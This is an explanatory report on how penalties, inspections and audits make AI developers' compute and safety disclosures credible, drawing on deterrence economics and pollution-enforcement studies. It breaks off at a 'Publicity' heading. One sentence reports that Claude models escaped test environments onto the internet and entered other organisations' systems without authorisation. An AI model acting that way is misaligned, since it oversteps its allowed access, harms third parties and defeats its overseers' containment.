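# Enforcement and sanctions behind AI compute audits and developer disclosures

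## What are compute audits and developer disclosures, and what does it mean for them to be credible?

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI depend on facts that only a few companies hold, such as how a developer trained its models, what dangers it found in its own tests, and what went wrong after release. Developer disclosures are statements in which a company publishes such facts or gives them to a regulator. In a compute audit, which is narrower, an outsider checks what a developer or data centre owner has said about its compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Both matter mostly for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Several laws now require disclosures from these companies. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how much such requirements achieve without penalties.

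### Compute and compute thresholds

Engineers count compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, usually written as FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total for a training run to the distance a car has travelled. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

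A developer also needs data and algorithms, but these are information, so anyone with a copy can share it almost for free and without outsiders noticing. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, wired together in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. There were also few suppliers when it was written: Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relies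 on. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Compute monitoring means any method of learning who holds AI chips and what they do with them. Finding a data center provides only part of this information. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a large cluster of chips doesn't prove that someone is training a frontier model.

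A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations; a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked, had one at 10^26. Thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, an outsider can in principle verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But training compute is a poor measure of danger, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use it only to pick out models for notification and closer scrutiny. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise treat thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want regulators to be free to replace the metric if it stops working.

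A compute threshold can stop working in two ways. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold catches more and more models, so Epoch AI says regulators must either cope with the numbers or keep raising it. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models and that Anthropic now recommends 10^25, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another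 user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic released these figures voluntarily; the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

### What gets reported, and on whose word

The simplest disclosure is a report of training compute. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of models above a threshold report their current and planned training runs, along with the results of tests in which experts attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour. Customer records come from the cloud companies that rent chips to developers. A January 2024 Commerce proposal would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who train large models on their machines. A chip inventory lists which organisation holds which chips, and Sastry and colleagues examine the idea of an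 international registry of AI chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes short-notice on-site inspections in which inspectors interview staff and take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

Other documents concern the models and the company's conduct. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Anthropic, for instance, has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In an independent audit, an outsider with access to unpublished material judges whether the company's statements are true or its practices meet a standard. Six companies agreed to such audits in a White House accord of September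 2026, under which an external auditor is to assess whether each company's safety controls work.

The compute report, the safety framework and the incident report all rely on the developer's own account. A customer record relies on the cloud provider's account, so it adds independent evidence only when the provider and the developer are different companies. Google, for example, trains models in data centres it owns. An inventory relies on the chip owner's account until somebody compares it with the manufacturer's sales or counts the machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. It describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the compute provider confirms the notice before granting access to the chips.

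Even an audit may rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor takes on trust. In January 2026, they estimated when each level would be feasible, assuming for all but the lowest that someone funds the necessary research and preparation.

| Level | Length | Evidence bearing on compute | What it can catch | Feasible |
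|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own attestations about training | Glaring gaps; not undisclosed training runs or concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocated its compute | Negligence and cherry-picked results; fraud only by luck | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
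| 4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware, rewards for staff who reveal hidden compute | Active attempts to deceive | Perhaps late 2027 |

A compute figure that has passed a first-level audit is still, for most purposes, the developer's own figure. Limited access is the usual obstacle to checking it independently. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and that Anthropic redacted a good deal of the result. Anthropic's McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. An honest company can have that reason too, so outsiders can infer little from a redaction about whether the developer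 is hiding a problem.

### Credible reports and credible threats

In this debate, "credible" can describe a report that outsiders have reason to believe or a threat that a would-be violator has reason to fear will be carried out.

Outsiders may believe a report because they can check it. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI governance, proposes that developers or accredited auditors digitally sign the key entries in a model's documentation, so that nobody can alter them later without detection. Although a signature does not guarantee that the original entry is true, it records who stated what. This makes a false claim provable rather than merely arguable, and so makes deception riskier.

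A credible threat of punishment is a second reason to believe a disclosure. Suppose a regulator cannot see inside a data centre but knows that the penalty for a false compute figure would far outweigh anything the developer could gain from it. The regulator can then believe the figure without having to judge the developer's honesty. However heavy the penalty, this works only if the developer expects a real chance of being caught, so threats and checks are hard to study separately.

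The White House accord is an example of reporting with hardly any threat behind it. A company that withholds access or drops out risks embarrassment and perhaps some customers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no binding deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan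 (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The audits could still produce credible reports if the auditors get deep access and publish what they find.

The earlier record of voluntary disclosure is discouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they reveal, found that average transparency has fallen as the commercial stakes have risen, and that developers are most secretive about training data and compute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites this finding in arguing for disclosures that outsiders can score and machines can check. The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score doesn't show that the disclosures are true.

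### From duty to sanction

A penalty takes effect only after six things happen: a law imposes a duty, someone detects a breach, someone attributes it to the responsible party, an authority decides to act, it imposes a sanction, and it collects the money or has its order obeyed. Suppose a law requires a safety report for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer called Northlight trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Northlight declares only 8 × 10^25 and files no report.

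The duty can fail even if no one lies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of the main training stage, whereas the EU's law also counts later refinement and the generation of artificial training data. If Northlight spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and the rest on later stages, its declaration is correct under a loosely worded statute.

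If the statute counts all compute, detecting a false declaration then depends on a second source. Northlight rented 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day in total. At that rate, the declared run would have taken 23 days, but the actual run took 87. The cloud provider's customer record would immediately reveal the difference. If Northlight instead owned the data centre and no inspector ever visited, there would be no such record, and the false figure would go undetected.

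Even with the record, the regulator has to tie the extra 64 days to Northlight's model. Northlight may answer that a subsidiary had the chips, or that the chips were serving customers rather than training a model. Logs that the company cannot alter would settle the point. Without them, the regulator has only a suspicion and evidence of heavy electricity use. The regulator must then decide whether to act. An agency with a dozen staff may prefer a quiet correction to years in court, and a government that regards Northlight as a national asset may tell the agency to leave the company alone.

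The sanction has to be large enough to matter to the company. If Northlight's model earns $10 billion a year, a $1 million fine is less than an hour of revenue, and Northlight can treat it as a fee. Finally, the fine has to be collected, and the company may appeal for years or keep its assets in a country that will not enforce the judgment.

The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A developer pays only if four steps succeed in turn: detection, attribution, a decision to punish, and collection. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of paying is one in sixteen, and the expected penalty from a fine of 100 million dollars is 6.25 million dollars. If any of the four chances is zero, the expected penalty is zero, however large the fine. Northlight might have told the truth anyway, out of conviction or because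 its customers insisted on an audit.

### Three positions on penalties

The main dispute is over how far such other motives can be relied on. Some hold that penalties are indispensable because careless developers can compete by making the same claims as careful ones without paying for as much safety work. Brundage and colleagues describe this problem themselves, and add that selective participation in audits may put responsible companies at a disadvantage. On the view that penalties are indispensable, only penalizing careless developers removes their advantage, because a company that expects to lose from an honest report will otherwise delay or slant it.

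Others see penalties as one of several things that make audits and disclosures credible. Brundage and colleagues say that audits need standards with strong incentives to comply, but they look to government purchasing, insurance and the commercial advantage of a good audit for many of those incentives. Bommasani and colleagues emphasize outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detecting breaches, deterring them and building confidence as separate functions of verification. A party that only wants to prove its own compliance may not need the threat of a penalty.

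A third view is that penalties can do harm. Sastry and colleagues count diversion, evasion and circumvention among the risks of governing AI through compute, and harsher rules increase the incentive for all three. Penalties may also make disclosures less reliable, since a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a motive to look less closely for incidents. The effect depends largely on whether the fine is for having an incident, which discourages reporting, or for hiding one, which encourages it.

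## In theory, when does a reporting or audit rule need a penalty behind it?

A reporting rule needs a penalty when a firm can gain by breaking it and nothing else removes that gain. Economists have worked out how large the penalty must be and how often someone has to check. They have also found conditions under which firms publish unwelcome facts without the threat of a fine. These general results apply to tax returns and train tickets as much as to safety reports.

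### The gain from a breach and the expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary economic choice. People commit one if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this gives a short condition. Let g be the gain from a breach, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty. A firm that keeps its gain even when punished expects to make g − pF, so the rule deters it only if

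g < pF.

Suppose that hiding a fact from a regulator is worth $50 million to a firm. A $1 million fine would not deter the firm even if punishment were certain, because it would still come out $49 million ahead. With a $600 million fine, hiding the fact becomes unprofitable on average once the probability of punishment exceeds 50/600, or about 8.3%.

If the regulator also confiscates the gain, the firm expects (1 − p)g − pF from breaking the rule, so p has to exceed only g/(g + F) to deter it. That threshold is 7.7% for the $600 million fine and 98% for the $1 million fine, so confiscation makes the smaller fine a deterrent only if punishment is almost certain.

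A certain fine of $60 million and a 10% chance of a $600 million fine have the same expected penalty. Becker pointed out that the rare, heavy fine is cheaper for the state, because police and courts cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. But the two deter equally only if the firm is indifferent to risk. The rare, heavy fine has more effect on a firm that avoids risk, while the certain fine has more effect on one that seeks it. In the estimates available to Becker for seven serious crimes, the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the sentence, which he took as a sign that offenders seek risk.

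### Why a bigger fine may not reduce violations

In Becker's condition, p is a given number. In practice, an inspector chooses it based on what firms are likely to do, and firms act based on what they expect from the inspector. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Von Stengel (2014) defines it as a game in which an inspector with limited resources checks on a party with an incentive to violate its legal obligations. The field began with arms control in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

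In the simplest version, the inspector spends c on an inspection and values catching a violator at r. A firm caught in breach keeps its gain g from the breach but pays a penalty F.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector: −c; firm: 0 | Inspector: r − c; firm: g − F |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector: 0; firm: 0 | Inspector: 0; firm: g |

If the penalty F is larger than the firm's gain from violating, g, and the inspector's benefit from catching a violation, r, is larger than the cost of an inspection, c, then no fixed pair of choices is stable. When the firm always complies, the inspector does better by not checking. Once the checks stop, the firm violates, so the inspector resumes checking and the firm complies again. In equilibrium, both choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The firm is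 indifferent when g = pF, where p is the inspection rate, so the inspection rate is g/F. The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate multiplied by r equals c, so the violation rate is c/r.

The penalty does not appear in that last expression. Take g = $50 million and F = $600 million again, and suppose an inspection costs $2 million and catching a violator is worth $20 million to the inspector. The inspector checks 8.3% of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time. If lawmakers double the fine to $1.2 billion, the inspection rate halves to 4.2%, which saves the inspector money, but the firm still violates 10% of the time.

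Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached it again with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one in which they have more strategies. As Spengler summarises the argument, Becker's result holds only if the probability of detection does not respond to what offenders do.

The violation rate is constant only among fines that exceed the gain. Below that level the firm always violates, so raising the fine from $1 million to $600 million cuts violations from 100% to 10%. The result also requires r to stay the same when the fine changes, which it may not. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines, so r equals F. The share of passengers who dodge the fare is then the cost of a check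 divided by the fine, and doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

The inspector's incentives therefore matter as much as the fine. In the example, violations would halve to 5% if inspections cost half as much, or if the inspector placed twice as much value on catching someone. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, complained that legislators give agencies a mandate without an incentive to carry it out well. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could report that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for fur and textile labelling and settled 213 cases. Stigler objected that such counts are a poor way to decide how much enforcement to have.

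### Committing to inspections in advance

The 10% violation rate arises because the inspector cannot promise to keep checking honest firms. If the inspector could bind itself to an inspection rate and announce it before firms chose whether to comply, any rate above 8.3% would make compliance the better choice for every firm. Violations would fall from 10% to zero, with almost the same amount of inspection work as before.

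Avenhaus analyses this case as an "inspector leadership" game and stresses that the announcement has to be credible. This is hard because once every firm complies, each inspection costs $2 million and finds nothing. An inspector with discretion over its budget will want to skip some inspections, and firms know it. A quota written into law, or a budget reserved for inspections, would make the promise easier to believe. Commitment also makes the larger fine useful, because a larger fine lowers the inspection rate that the inspector has to promise.

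False alarms raise the rate needed to deter violations. If a false alarm costs an honest firm $60 million and has a 5% chance of happening, honesty costs the firm $3 million on average, and the required rate rises from 8.3% to 8.8%. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, the inspected party does not always comply when the two sides choose simultaneously, but it does once the inspector credibly announces how strict the test will be.

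The timing of inspections matters when a breach earns more the longer it stays hidden. Suppose a breach earns $50 million over a year, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is sure to find it. Any fine above $50 million is then enough to deter it, even without other inspections. If the inspector adds one reliable visit halfway through the year, no breach can last longer than six months or earn more than $25 million, so a fine just above $25 million is enough.

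### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why a firm often cannot profit from keeping quiet the way the firm discussed so far has. In Grossman's example, a seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

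The same argument applies to firms and safety. Suppose three firms look alike from outside, but one is careful, one middling and one careless. A customer who could tell them apart would pay them $90 million, $60 million and $30 million respectively. If all three stay silent, the customer pays each the average, $60 million. The careful firm therefore publishes its test results and gets $90 million. The customer now knows that a silent firm is either middling or careless, and offers $45 million. The middling firm then publishes too and gets $60 million. The only firm still silent must be the careless one, which gets $30 million whether it publishes or not. The customer has learned how careful each firm is without any firm being fined.

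Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman facing a buyer, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". Unravelling doesn't require competition between sellers, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist. Buyers compare its statement with the better statements it could have made if they were true.

The lower price acts as the penalty here, so someone must be able to respond to a firm's silence by paying less. A regulator that can neither refuse a licence nor send an inspector has no way to make a firm worse off for staying silent, even if it suspects the firm is hiding something. Neither do people who live with a risk but buy nothing from the firm that creates it.

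The audience also has to know that the firm has a result to hide. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no result. Suppose that half of all tests in the three-firm example are inconclusive. If only careless firms hide their results, the average silent firm is worth $52.5 million to the customer. A middling firm with a conclusive result still prefers to publish it and be valued at $60 million, but a careless firm with a bad result gains $22.5 million by hiding it. A law could require every firm to run a conclusive test and publish the result, but enforcing it would require some way of finding out whether firms had complied.

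Unravelling can also stop before full disclosure for other reasons. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. This is a reason for a regulator to choose the questions itself. A 2005 paper by To describes firms or people who withhold good news because announcing it would make them look too eager, and tests the idea by looking at whether academics call themselves "Dr" in voicemail greetings. A duty to disclose helps them because nobody infers anything from their compliance.

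### When lying costs nothing

Both proofs assume that sellers cannot lie. Milgrom's salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, either because the buyer can test the product or because truth-in-advertising laws apply. Grossman distinguishes laws that require disclosure from laws against fraud, and finds that a disclosure law adds little where a law against lying already works. This finding does not cover markets without a law against lying.

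Without that law, if the customer has no way of checking, the careless firm claims to be careful, as the other two do. The customer cannot tell which firm is careless and pays each of them $60 million.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied messages of this kind, which economists call cheap talk because lying carries no penalty. They found that such messages can convey some information if the two sides' interests are close enough, but only in coarse categories. Suppose a factory's hazard is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants restrictions that match it, while the owner wants them 10 points looser. The owner can then credibly report at most whether the hazard is below or above 70. The regulator responds to "below" by setting restrictions at 35, the average for that range, and to "above" by setting them at 85. An owner whose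 hazard is exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either, and so has no preference between the two reports. If the owner wants restrictions 25 or more points looser, no report is believable. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.

Most real reports fall between these extremes, since lying is possible but has consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models this middle ground and gives random tax audits with penalties as one source of lying costs. As these costs become very high, reports come close to the truth. As they become low, claims grow inflated and many different senders make the same ones. In between, nearly everyone exaggerates and the audience discounts their claims. Even honest senders are pushed to exaggerate, because the audience would discount an accurate report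 too and think the sender worse than it is.

Becker's condition sets the minimum fine for lying. The careless firm gains $60 million by passing for the careful one, so if a false report has a 10% chance of leading to punishment, the fine must exceed $600 million. A regulator doesn't need to fine firms for silence as long as something deters false statements, but deterring them may take a very large fine when outsiders can rarely check them.

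That fine can be smaller if the firm has to repeat the offence. Stigler notes that if each offence has probability p of detection, the chance of at least one conviction over n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A firm that must repeat the same lie in twelve quarterly reports, each with a separate 8.3% chance of exposure, has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. If the whole deception is worth $50 million, a single fine of about $77 million would deter it.

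Some facts are too complicated to check, and for those Grossman suggests warranties. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down. If a car is worth $20,000 when it runs and $5,000 when it does not, a promise to pay $15,000 on a breakdown leaves the buyer equally well off either way, so the buyer does not need to know the car's quality. Buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less protection. The warranty is in effect a penalty the seller sets for itself, and it protects the buyer only if the seller can pay.

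### The price of refusing an audit

A firm with something to hide may keep the auditor out rather than lie. Becker's account of offences allows for this, because the number of offences of one type depends partly on the punishments for other types, and offenders switch between them.

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of being selected for an audit, an audit finds a breach nine times out of ten, and the fine is again $600 million. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × $600 million, or $54 million, just enough to deter a breach worth $50 million. But suppose refusing the audit costs only $1 million. A guilty firm will then refuse whenever it is selected, avoiding the $600 million fine and reducing its expected penalty to 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000.

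In this example, refusing the audit has to cost more than $500 million to restore deterrence. It has to cost more than $540 million, the expected penalty from letting the auditor in, to make a guilty firm comply. If the audit never missed a breach, that expected penalty would be the full $600 million. Lawmakers seldom know how good an audit will be, so the safe rule is to make refusing cost at least as much as failing. The rule also has to cover partial refusals, such as deleting records or delaying until they are out of date.

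Honest firms may also want to refuse an audit, because it can expose trade secrets. If an audit costs an honest firm $20 million and refusal costs $1 million, honest and guilty firms both refuse, and the regulator learns nothing from a refusal. If the penalty for refusal is $100 million, the honest firm accepts the audit and the guilty firm still refuses, so refusal becomes evidence of guilt. This is the same unravelling as before, except that a fine starts it. Better protection for trade secrets would have a similar effect by lowering the honest firm's cost of being audited.

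### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot pay more in fines than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm will treat the possible liability as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

The penalty F in Becker's condition is therefore the smaller of the fine and the firm's assets. If a firm with $400 million in assets could gain $50 million from a breach, a $600 million fine deters it only if the chance of punishment is at least 12.5%. No fine would deter a firm with $40 million in assets from the same breach, because it would gain more than it could lose even if punishment were certain. The same limit undermines Grossman's warranties, since a firm that would go bankrupt before paying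 can offer a warranty it could not honor.

The legal standard affects whether a firm with too few assets to cover the harm it might cause will still take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 4% to 1%, which makes it worth taking because it prevents $3 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for every accident it causes, the precaution lowers such a firm's expected payment by 3% of its assets, so only a firm with more than about $67 million will take it. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm pays nothing, the precaution saves 4% of its assets, so $50 million is enough. Shavell proves the general result that negligence gives these firms a stronger incentive to take care, because taking care removes their liability.

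Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Firms will not buy full cover voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium in the $30,000 example would pay for losses they would never have borne. If insurers can observe how careful a firm is and price accordingly, compulsory cover restores the incentive to take care. If they cannot, it can make matters worse. A utility with $200 million of its own at risk might train its staff properly, but stop once an insurer covers the loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, also finds that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what insurers can observe. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets avoids this problem, but excludes smaller firms that could have paid for the average harm they cause.

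Lawmakers can also use measures that don't depend on the firm's own assets. In the 1986 paper, Shavell considers making parent companies liable, which helps if they have money at stake and some control over the firm. Direct safety regulation works if the regulator knows which precautions to require. Prison can still deter people who have no money left to lose, though it is costly for society.

### Keeping small breaches small

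Very large penalties for small offences can leave offenders with little reason to avoid bigger ones, even when firms can pay the penalties. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. To deter someone who has already decided to steal from taking the larger sum, the law needs a heavier punishment for the larger theft. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Stigler wants expected penalties to rise with the gain, so that no offender profits by committing a bigger offence. The state can achieve part of this rise by pursuing serious cases harder, which increases p instead of F.

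A late report should carry a smaller penalty than a false one. If both carry a $600 million fine, a firm that has missed the deadline has nothing more to lose by inventing the figures, and might escape punishment altogether. Similarly, a firm that an honest report would bankrupt risks nothing further by lying.

Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence too. Stigler points out that wrongful convictions reduce the difference between the punishment an offender can expect and what a law-abiding person can expect, in addition to harming the victims and reducing confidence in the system.

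Marginal deterrence also complicates the penalty for refusing an audit. Before the audit, the regulator does not know whether the firm is hiding a clerical error or a serious fraud. If the penalty for refusal is only as large as the penalty for a typical breach, the firms with the worst breaches will refuse. The penalty for refusal therefore has to match the penalty for the worst breach the audit could find. A firm that opens its records faces a penalty based on what the auditor finds, so a firm with a minor breach has good reason to let the auditor in.

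## What has made companies obey inspection and reporting rules in other industries?

Economists have measured how often firms lie when lying carries little risk, and how much fining one firm changes what its neighbours do. Most of this work is on polluting industries, because an outsider with the right instrument can compare what a factory reports with what it emits. The best evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the audit rules for about half of a group of factories and kept the existing rules for the rest.

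### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules allow the regulator to strike off an auditor who files a false report, and to close a plant that files no audit and cut off its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten of the plants that appeared to be covered filed nothing. Those that did file paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for the audit, although measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly would have cost about 40,000.

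*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement, which the researchers and the regulator tested on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the engineers re-measured some of those auditors' readings near the end of the experiment.

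Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne dust, but engineers found 59% of the same plants over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where real readings were much rarer.

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
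| Researchers assign and pay the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from hired auditors falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors cannot explain the change. Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when the bonus began.

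The experiment added no fine for false reports. An inaccurate auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, and perhaps its place in a well-paid scheme. That risk was enough to discourage false reports once lying no longer brought in customers and auditors knew that someone would re-measure one reading in five.

Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the comparison plants, and nearly all of the difference came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

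The regulator's own files suggest this was because heavy penalties were much more likely for plants far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where an inspector found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the plant was at more than ten times the limit. The audits became much more believable without heavier penalties, but they changed what plants did mainly where a heavy penalty was likely to follow.

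### Twice as many inspections

The same team also tested inspections by the regulator's own staff. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the Gujarat regulator doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute this to poor targeting of the random inspections. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty.

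The effects of targeting and penalties are hard to separate here, because random visits usually found moderate breaches at most, and this regulator seldom used its harshest measures against those. *Inspections and emissions in India* (1997), a World Bank paper, also found that formal inspections did little to reduce emissions, and named the low chance of enforcement and the low penalties as possible reasons. A quota of random inspections would help an inspector keep a promise to go on checking honest firms, but it would also use up visits on plants where inspectors find few breaches, or few that anyone will punish.

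Firms may also break a rule because keeping it is expensive. In a later Gujarat experiment, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues helped the regulator set up a market where plants could trade permits to emit fine particles. Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, while plants under the ordinary limits complied 66% of the time. The two figures measure compliance with different duties, but buying permits gives a plant that cannot clean up cheaply a legal alternative.

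### What one fine does to the neighbours

American paper mills report their own discharges to the regulator every month, so they resemble AI developers more closely than plants audited by an outsider do. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tracks 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators recorded 423 violations of the limits on two common water pollutants and carried out 2,132 inspections, about one per mill per year. They imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

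In the year after a fine, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of this drop came from mills changing their beliefs about the regulator, since the mills that had not been fined improved nearly as much as the one that had. The effect on the other mills shrank to a reduction of about 27% in the second year. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal orders and notices that carried no fine. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine.

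The estimate depends on statistical controls for differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit likely violators, because states do not impose fines at random. A crude comparison of years that followed a fine with other years gives a similar figure, a drop of 62%.

The results also depend on the mills' reports being honest. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills admitted to more violations in months when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. They concede that a mill that cleaned up quickly for a visit would pass this check. Such a mill would have had time to prepare, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with management beforehand and a court ruling prohibited purely random inspections. Still, mills had a good reason to be honest, because deliberately falsifying a report could send an employee to prison, while exceeding a limit could lead to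 a fine for the company.

### Publicity

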